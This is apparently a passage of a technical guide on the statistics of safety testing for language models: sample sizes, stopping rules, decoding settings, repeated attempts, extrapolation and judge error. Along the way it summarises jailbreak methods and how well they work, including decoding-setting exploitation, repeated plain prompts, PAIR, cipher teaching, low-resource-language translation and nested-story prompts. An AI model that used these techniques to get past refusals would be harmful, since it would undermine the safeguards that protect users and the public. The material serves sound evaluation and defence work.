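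The mixed model gives more precise estimates because it makes extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, though testers can check some of them against the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, and r reflects the same split. In a NIST example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid. But their answers to any one table question were more consistent, and the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeating table questions therefore adds less information than repeating logic questions.

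NIST's data are accuracy scores, most of them well away from 0% and 100%. A mixed model is harder to fit when a language model never breaches. If the language model's ability to resist is a free parameter, its best-fitting value is infinite, and the tester needs a prior to get a finite estimate.

### A Bayesian model of prompt injection tests

Llewellyn and colleagues built a model that includes such a prior and finds the clusters itself by grouping prompts with similar embeddings. It assumes that every prompt in a cluster has the same breach probability and gives that probability a uniform prior. Because the number of clusters is uncertain, the model averages over many possible groupings. The overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates, so an attack with twenty rewordings counts no more than an attack with one.

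A test of the clustered model used four Garak attack sets of 36 to 64 prompts and ran each prompt 25 times on two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The clustered model reduced prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods. It also changed the comparison between the two language models on one set, which tries to make a model print terminal control codes. The plain average breach rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but the clustered model gave 26% and 24%. With clusters labelled by hand, Mamba's rate was lower, at 20% against 23%. Clustering can change a breach rate as well as its interval, because groups of near-copies may dominate a plain average.

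For Mamba on the control-code set, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the clustered model's ran from 24% to 28%. The narrower interval seems odd because clustering lowers the effective sample size, which would normally widen it. But the clustered model's overall rate is an average over the clusters in the test, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty from which clusters were included. The interval therefore applies to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

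The uniform prior also fits clean runs poorly. Suppose 20 unrelated cases each formed a cluster and none breached in five runs. The prior would put each case's estimated rate at 1 in 7, and the interval for the average would be roughly 9% to 20%, which excludes zero. The researchers deliberately chose attacks with success rates above zero, so their results don't test this situation.

### Choosing n and when to stop

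If independent cases are available, new cases are a better use of the budget than repeat runs of old ones. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging the safety of AI systems, requires the usual 299 clean trials for a rate below 1% to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A tester who plans five runs per case and expects a correlation of r = 0.5 between runs of the same case needs 180 cases and 900 responses to reach that count. If r is 1, the test needs 299 cases and 1,495 responses, although one run per case would be enough.

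Miller's sample-size formula for planning a comparison between two models combines the smallest gap worth detecting, the accepted error rates, the variation between questions and the number of answers per question. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures assume scores spread across the whole range, but rare breaches have different variances.

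A stopping rule affects how a breach count should be interpreted, even when the trials are independent. If a model's true breach rate is 1%, and many testers each stop at the first breach and report one divided by the number of trials, their reported rates will average 4.7%, because early breaches produce very high figures. The stopping rule also changes the upper limit. One breach in 100 trials gives a one-sided upper limit of 4.7% if the tester had planned 100 trials, but 3.0% if the tester had planned to stop at the first breach, because 99 clean trials came before it.

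Adding trials after a bad result errs in the other direction, by making a false claim more likely. A tester plans 299 trials to show that the breach rate is below 1%, sees one breach, and continues to 473 trials. If 473 trials had been planned from the start, one breach would still have supported the claim. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, the second chance raises the probability of a false claim from 5% to 7.6%. A tester who may want a second stage can plan it in advance and divide the 5% between the stages.

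In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an offline setting in a coding benchmark's grader wrongly rejects working patches. Before collecting data, they sealed the protocol and analysis code, chose 120 tasks by a seeded random order, and set a minimum of 200 usable patches. In simulations with a true rejection rate of 5%, this design detected the problem with probability 0.95 if rejections were independent and 0.88 if they clustered by task.

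### Crashed runs and trials that could not fail

The grader study found no wrong rejections among 281 usable patches, which the rule of three would turn into a bound of about 1%. Ding and colleagues didn't use that figure. For 222 of the patches, written in languages other than Go, the offline setting changed nothing, so those trials could not have produced a rejection. The remaining 59 patches came from 25 tasks. They published three upper limits:

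| What the denominator contains | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 59 Go patches, if independent | 4.95% |
| 25 tasks, if independent | 11.29% |
| 59 patches plus 13 unusable ones, all 13 counted as rejections | 27.17% |

The limits in the table apply to different quantities; the second is for the share of tasks with at least one rejection. Ding and colleagues calculated the limits after seeing the results, and say so. None of the limits excludes the 3% rate that the study was designed to test.

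Prompt injection tests have the same problem when an agent never opens the email that contains the attack. If 100 runs produce no breaches but the agent opens the email in 60 of them, only those 60 runs are evidence that it resists the attack, and the upper bound on its breach rate once it opens the email is 5%. All 100 runs still count towards the bound on how often the whole task ends in a breach.

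Evaluators need a rule for counting crashed runs because crashes may not happen at random. An agent that has started to follow an attacker's instructions may take more steps and hit a time limit more often. Suppose 10 of 100 runs crash and the other 90 show no breach. Dropping the crashes gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the breach rate. Counting them all as breaches gives a rate of 10% and an upper bound of about 16%. The right figure lies somewhere between these two treatments, and a report that gives only "0 of 90" leaves out that range.

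Papers differ on which runs they drop. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks hidden in web pages, leaves failed and malformed responses out of its detection scores, along with refusals unless it explicitly counts them as flags. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, records the number of invalid runs and technical failures beside each rate's numerator and denominator, so a reader can recalculate the rate under another rule. Replacing a failed run with a fresh one is riskier, because the tester has usually seen how it failed. When a reference solution failed one of its control runs in a follow-up study, Ding and colleagues kept the task, did not repeat the run, and declared the follow-up inconclusive, as their plan required.

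### Attacks that take many turns

An attack spread over several messages is one trial. The fourth message depends on the replies to the first three, so the turns are not independent. Twenty-five conversations of four turns each, all without a breach, give an upper bound of 11%, and counting them as 100 trials would wrongly lower it to 3%. Counting turns also lowers the measured breach rate. If 5 of the 25 conversations end in a breach, the rate is 20% per conversation but 5% per turn, and the rate per conversation is the relevant one for an attacker who can send several messages.

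*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses the whole episode as its unit and runs tasks repeatedly to measure reliability. If c of n runs pass, it estimates the chance that k runs would all pass as the number of ways to choose k passing runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. An agent that passes four runs out of five has an estimated 60% chance of passing both of two runs. This is a good use of repeated runs because the claim is about consistency on the same tasks.

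An automated search that keeps revising its attack on a case also counts as a single trial. Li and colleagues let an adaptive attacker use up to 50 episodes on each of 30 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without the defence and in none with it, which they report as 0 of 30 with a Wilson interval reaching 11.4%. The defence also blocked 157 calls to the attackers' target actions. Counting these as 0 of 157 would have given a bound of 1.9%, but the calls were not independent because they came from the same 30 cases.

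## Decoding settings and repeated attempts

Random sampling can produce a refusal on one run and a breach on another, so the breach rate depends on the decoding settings and on how many responses the tester collects for each case.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

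$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads the probability out. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this makes the output deterministic, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

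Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the model has only four possible first tokens. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, "Sure" begins a helpful answer, and "Subject" begins the email itself. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. If the first token settles whether the response is a breach, the settings have these effects:

| Setting | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Subject" | Chance of a breach |
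|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91.3% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 49.0% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 24.8% |
| Temperature 1, top-k = 2 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p = 0.95 | 71.4% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 0% | 8.2% |

A real response contains hundreds of such choices and can change direction partway through, so the link between settings and breaches is less simple. But the same model can have a breach rate of 0% or 25% on the same request, depending on settings that many papers leave out.

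### What one greedy response per case can show

Greedy decoding gives each case a yes or a no. For the phishing request the answer is no, and it would be no whether the chance of a breach under sampling were 1% or 40%, as long as a refusal token ranked first. If all of Model A's 100 cases were like the phishing request, a greedy test would find 0 breaches, while one sampled response per case at temperature 1 would produce about ten. The 3% upper bound would be correct for the greedy rate but would not apply to a product that samples.

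Greedy decoding can also overstate the rate. If "Sure" had a probability of 40% and the refusals were split between "I" at 35% and "Sorry" at 25%, the greedy response would always be a breach, but sampling would produce one only 40% of the time.

Over many cases these errors can cancel out. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant bad behaviour in a model through its training data, compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 on three models. The mean attack success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling, and the two rates for each attack configuration differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. An average rate can therefore stay almost the same when the decoding mode changes, but similar averages don't show that the same cases breached.

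In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across the five runs. This rose to 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The instability was concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. Nearly 90% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm, although Larsen sorted the prompts into these groups by keyword.

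For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from many responses 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice suits a tester who wants to know a prompt's usual label, but it is too lenient for one looking for breaches, because a prompt that breaches one time in ten is still usually labelled a refusal.

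Higher temperatures make labels less stable but don't always produce more breaches. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suggests that the text was too incoherent to be helpful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failures became more common as temperature rose, but still occurred at low temperatures. Because the direction of the effect varies, a tester can't correct a rate measured at one temperature to estimate the rate at another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found harmful responses at every temperature it tested, and warns that three or fewer responses per prompt can miss them.

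### Why temperature zero still varies

Hosted models often give different responses to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should give the same response every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions changes with the shape of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the scores then differ in their last digits, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The rest of the response can then differ too.

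An older explanation is that responses vary because parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab rejected it in a September 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), because the calculation usually contains no step that depends on which core finishes first. They attributed the variation to the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a customer cannot control which batch a request lands in. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that one prompt sent 1,000 times through vLLM, a popular program for running language models, produced 80 different responses. After the lab rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000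 responses were identical.

Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies variation from reusing stored calculations from earlier requests with the same opening text, using requests sent one at a time. It also cites a measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

A safety test needs to account for how often such differences turn a refusal into a breach. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. On three small models, an automated scorer's labels changed for 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge questions. He then read 63 of the changed items and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded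 refusals that the scorer had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

Kadadekar then reran 55 items whose scores had changed, including some knowledge questions. The label changed again in 22 of them with standard vLLM and in none with batch-invariant calculations, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes. In a wider test of 15 models, the share of changed labels ranged from 0% to 2.39%, with 159 labels changing from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

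If batching changes 0.16% of labels, about one in seven greedy tests of 100 cases would contain at least one changed label. This effect is far smaller than the sampling error on 100 cases. Larsen's figure of 5% to 12% at temperature zero is much higher, partly because he compared five runs, used three labels, and had a judge that gave inconsistent verdicts. For one of his models, the judge's inconsistency alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed. Repeated runs at temperature zero are therefore nearly copies of each other and add very little to the effective sample size.

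### A flat average over changing cases

In 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could break through a model's refusals by changing only the decoding settings. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how the method, Generation Exploitation, sent each harmful prompt unaltered under 49 combinations of settings and collected eight responses from each, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the worst response, and a judge labelled that one. On Llama 2 13B Chat the attack succeeded on 89% of prompts. Huang and colleagues compared this with 31% for GCG, which searches for a nonsense suffix to add to the prompt, but GCG got only one response per prompt. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being a breach, 392 responses will include at least one breach 98% of the time.

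Chouldechova and colleagues separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They used the same 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts and the same 49 combinations of settings, but collected 49 responses to each prompt under each combination and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the breach rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every combination and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one breach in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature, top-k and top-p.

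The breach rates of individual prompts explain the difference. At low temperatures, most prompts breached almost always or almost never. As temperature rose, many prompts that had breached reliably did so less often, while many that had never breached began to breach occasionally. These changes cancelled out in the average. Suppose that at one setting 20 of 100 prompts always breach and 80 never do, and at another setting all 100 breach 20% of the time. The single-response rate is 20% in both, but with 49 responses per prompt, the share of prompts that breach at least once is still 20% at the first setting and practically 100% at the second.

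This result does not hold for every model, since the single-response rate of the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat rose more clearly with temperature. Still, most of the gain that Huang and colleagues attributed to the settings came from combining varied responses with many tries.

Repeating a plain prompt can rival seemingly far more sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 published prompts that include the question about dating apps to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. With 50 responses per prompt and no jailbreak, 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that the judge counted as a breach. The study that published the prompts had reported 31% for one response and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the prompts are harmless, but it suggests that a new jailbreak with 50 tries per prompt should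 have to beat 50 plain repetitions.

### From one attempt to K attempts

Selvi's *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (2024), written for the security company NCC Group, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query. A database responds to the same input in the same way every time, so an SQL injection that fails once will fail again if repeated. In Selvi's example, a prompt injection fails and then succeeds when he repeats it unchanged, and he advises testers to send each attack several times.

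Let p be the chance that one response to a case is a breach. K independent responses all avoid a breach with probability (1 − p)^K, so

$$P(\text{at least one breach in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

For p = 1% and K = 90, 0.99^90 is 0.405, so the chance of at least one breach is about 60%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
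| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the breach rate per attempt is p, an attacker has a 95% chance of success after about 3/p attempts. This follows from the same calculation as the rule of three. At a rate of exactly 1%, an attacker needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of a breach, which is also the number of clean trials a tester needs to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

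The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the model samples each response independently. Under strictly greedy decoding, repeating an identical prompt doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

At Model A's upper bound, (1 − p)^100 is 0.05, so (1 − p)^50 is its square root, 0.224. A result of 0 breaches in 100 sampled trials is therefore still consistent with a 78% chance of a breach within 50 attempts at a case. This is an upper bound, and the true chance is probably lower. If Model A's true breach rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. The 100 trials are too few to distinguish these two rates, although they imply very different risks from an attacker with 50 attempts.

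### When cases have different rates

The formula above holds for a single case. A test set contains easy and hard cases, so the share of cases that breach within K attempts is the average over all of them:

$$\text{rate at } K = 1 - E\big[(1-p)^K\big]$$

E stands for the average over cases. Putting the average p into the simpler formula gives a different answer, as three sets of 100 cases with the same average of 1% show:

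| How the breach rates are spread | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 cases at 10%, 90 at zero | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 1 case at 100%, 99 at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average breach rate, the rate at K is highest when every case has the same rate, so a calculation from the average alone gives an upper limit. This is why, in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, breaches occurred in only about half as many scenarios as the average rate implied. The 78% for Model A is likewise an upper limit on the share of cases that would breach within 50 attempts.

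The ranking of two models can also reverse as K grows. Suppose four of Model B's 100 cases always breach and the rest never do, while Model A has 20 cases that breach 1% of the time and 80 that never do. With one response per case, Model B scores 4%, and Model A has an 82% chance of scoring 0%. With 50 attempts per case, Model B's rate is still 4%, but Model A's expected rate is about 8%. Model B is therefore safer against anyone willing to make more than 22 attempts per case, although Model A looks safer in a single-attempt test.

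### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every case 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from 100 attempts per case. Their method, SABER, assumes that the breach rates of the cases follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester counts the breaches for each case, fits the curve to the counts and extrapolates. If n is the number of attempts made and N the number to predict, the main formula is

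$$\text{rate at } N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{rate at } n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter α controls how quickly the remaining cases are breached as attempts increase. Suppose 75% of cases have been breached within 100 attempts and α is 0.37. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbreached share by 0.1^0.37, or about 0.43, so it falls from 25% to 10.7% and the predicted breach rate is 89.3%. A larger α means faster growth in the breach rate, although one passage of the paper has this reversed.

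Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They combined three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which gave 12 pairings. For each pairing they collected 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the true rates, then used a random 100 of them to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which puts each prompt's observed breach rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the rate because it treats any prompt with no breaches in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

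| Pairing | True rate at 1,000 | SABER | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench's judge | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-based judge | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Trained suffix writer, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench's judge | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |

The attack that makes random changes to the text was behind the trained suffix writer at the first attempt but ahead by the 15th, an example of the reversal described above. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of prompts. Using 200 attempts per prompt, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three pairings, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

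The fit is less reliable than the average error suggests. Two of the 12 pairings failed a check of the beta assumption, and a third, which was marginal, had the largest prediction error, 6 points. Feng and colleagues note that the method tends to predict too low, which in a safety test means understating the risk. A beta distribution also implies that every case breaches eventually. If some cases are unbreakable, the rate levels off below 100%, and the paper gives an extended formula that requires an estimate of their share. Feng and colleagues used one set of prompts and did not test the most expensive frontier models, so the method's accuracy on heavily defended systems is unknown.

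After a clean run the method predicts 0% for any number of attempts, so the tester has to go back to an upper bound.

### Reporting a distribution over settings

Attacks also have settings, such as the number of rounds or the prompt template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers should report all the settings tried, not just one. They ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts. PAIR uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt, and they tried it with three templates and one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a cipher and sends the request in code, and they tried 36 variants.

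Two measures supplement the usual breach rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is (best − mean)/best, which is 0 when all variants do equally well and close to 1 when only one works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts that at least one variant breaks.

| Attack and target model | Best variant | Mean of variants | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
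| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that the best variant's breach rate understates what an attacker can achieve, because different variants break different prompts and an attacker can try several. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant broke 17% of prompts and all 36 together broke 43%.

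That reply is right about the attacker, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety. Each of the 36 variants produced one response per prompt, so Union Coverage also reflects 36 attempts per prompt, and the study did not run the best variant 36 times per prompt for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues' results suggest that repetition alone could account for a good part of the gain if the model was sampling.

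The mean depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. The best bijection variant on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so it was a plain request after a worked example, and no variant that encoded the text got above 28%. Adding more weak ciphers to the grid would lower the mean and raise the Variant Sensitivity Measure, even though the danger would be the same. The best rate is biased upward because the tester chooses the best variant using the same prompts that supply its score. If 36 variants all had a true rate of 10%, the highest of 36 independent results on 100 prompts would typically be 16% or 17%. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the variant on one set of prompts and measuring its rate on another.

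Despite these weaknesses, the full grid of results is more useful than any summary of it, and the tester has already produced it. It also lets readers distinguish the best single setting for all prompts from the best setting for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for both, though on Mistral-7B the first gives 81% and the second 100%.

### What to state with the rate

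A report of a breach rate should include the temperature, top-p, top-k, maximum response length and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and a model may refuse at one level and comply at another. For tests at temperature zero, the report should also include the serving software and whether the requests ran in batches. If the provider does not let customers see or change a setting, the report should note that.

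The right decoding settings for a test depend on who controls them. In a consumer app, the operator fixes them, so the tester should use the app's settings. A programming interface often lets developers and attackers set the temperature, so the test should cover the range the interface allows.

The report should then state K, whether the attacker could learn from earlier attempts, and the scoring rule. "Breached in any of K responses" and "breached in the response that a scoring model picked" are different rules, although Chouldechova and colleagues found only a modest gap between their results.

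Finally, it should give the rate at several values of K, such as 1, 10 and 50, and one set of runs is enough for this. If a tester collects m responses to a case and c of them are breaches, the estimated chance of at least one breach in K attempts, for any K up to m, is

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that all K responses are clean, calculated by counting combinations in the same way that *DUMA-Bench* does for passing runs. For a case with 1 breach in 10 responses, this chance is 50% at K = 5. Averaging it over the cases gives the rate at K = 5, and the same logs are enough to calculate all the other points on the curve.

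Sampling more responses per case also lowers the upper bound on the breach rate when no breaches occur. If Model A had no breaches in 50 sampled responses to each of its 100 cases, the tester could treat each case as one trial with a budget of 50 attempts. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% on the 50-attempt breach rate, compared with 78% after one response per case.

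## How the judge changes the rate

The bounds and sample sizes in the previous sections assume the judge's labels are correct. Judges make mistakes and differ in what they count as a breach. Nguyen and colleagues measured a breach rate of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another for the same attack.

### What each kind of judge counts

Keyword matching is the simplest method. A program searches the response for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and counts a breach if it finds none. It does not check whether the response answers the request. If a user asks for a phishing email, a reply that explains how much phishing costs companies each year counts as a breach. A reply that says "I'm sorry, but here is the email" and then gives a complete phishing email does not.

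A trained classifier is a model that has learned from human-labelled examples to give each response a risk score, and the tester decides which scores count as breaches. Nguyen and colleagues took theirs from the 2023 study of decoding settings by Huang and colleagues. That classifier was trained on pairs of responses in which people had chosen the one they preferred, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its definition of a breach is implicit in those examples, so a reader can't look it up.

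A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if the tester gives it a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions. StrongREJECT, a published rubric from 2024, combines three answers from the judge:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here r is 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a breach. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and does not count, but raising either rating to 4 gives 0.625, which does. The rubric treats a response with no specific, useful information as a refusal, so it comes closer than keyword matching to measuring whether the attacker got help, though it doesn't test whether the help would work.

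### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which gives 150 request-model pairs per attack. Their rubric judge was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
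| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a nested science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (a nonsense suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search over prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA (20 examples of harmful answers) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
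| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier and last under the rubric judge. It translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with little training text, and translates the answers back into English. Of Vicuna's 50 final responses, 31 merely translated the request. Asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, Vicuna gave a garbled restatement of the request, with neither a refusal nor a letter.

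No judge was consistently stricter than the others. Among DeepInception's 150 results, the classifier found no breaches and the rubric judge found 56. For translation, the classifier found 94 and the rubric judge found 4. These gaps don't show which judge was wrong, because the judges may apply different definitions of a breach and the study has no independent human labels for the individual responses.

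Changing the attempt budget also reversed a ranking under the same judge. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32% with the rubric judge. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for as many as 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had one response. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Cutting rewriting to one search also removed four of its five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

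In another experiment they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, all three judges had scored this model at 0%. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. Every request eventually produced a response without a refusal phrase, but some of these responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Reading the responses by hand gave a rate of about 42%, which the paper calls informal because the reader used only subjective criteria. If that figure is roughly right, repetition alone extracted harmful answers from a model that had refused every request when asked once, and keyword matching made the effect look more than twice as large as it was.

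Nguyen and colleagues list several limits. They tested three small models on 50 requests, ran the full experiment once, and claim no statistical significance for any difference. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a StrongREJECT judge, and it also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided the search in PAIR. The persuasion attack ranked first with the rubric judge, and all 50 of Vicuna's responses to it received the maximum score. Scores that uniform are worth checking by hand. When an attack produced several responses, the paper's records don't fully show which ones each judge received. Chance can't explain a gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, but the order of the middle attacks could easily change in a second run.

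### Correcting the rate for judge error

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the judge labels as breaches, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels as safe. The observed rate combines the real breaches that the judge catches with the safe responses that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true})$$

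Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

If a judge catches 80% of breaches and never raises a false alarm, the formula reduces to dividing the observed rate by 0.8. This raises Model A's bound from 2.95% to the 3.7% given earlier. The correction has to be applied to the bound, because dividing the measured rate of zero by 0.8 still gives zero.

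A weaker judge raises the bound much further. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on agents that handle transactions, reports on a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper warns that this figure counts patterns, not single responses, but a sensitivity of 20% per response would put Model A's bound at 14.8%. It also argues that a 0% rate from a judge can't bound the true rate without human labels, which is right, since the judge's sensitivity is then unknown.

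If the judge catches every breach but flags 2% of safe responses, a model that never breaches will produce about two apparent breaches in 100 trials and score 0 of 100 only 13% of the time. Model B's four breaches look less certain with such a judge, because a model that never breaches would get four or more in 14% of tests. If the judge instead has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the formula corrects Model B's rate from 4% to 2.6%. With this second judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

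Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a human-labelled sample. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ safe responses, and q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ breaches. If people had labelled 100 safe responses and 100 breaches to test Model B's judge, the corrected interval (with a small-sample adjustment) would run from 0% to about 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 9.8% for the uncorrected Wilson interval.

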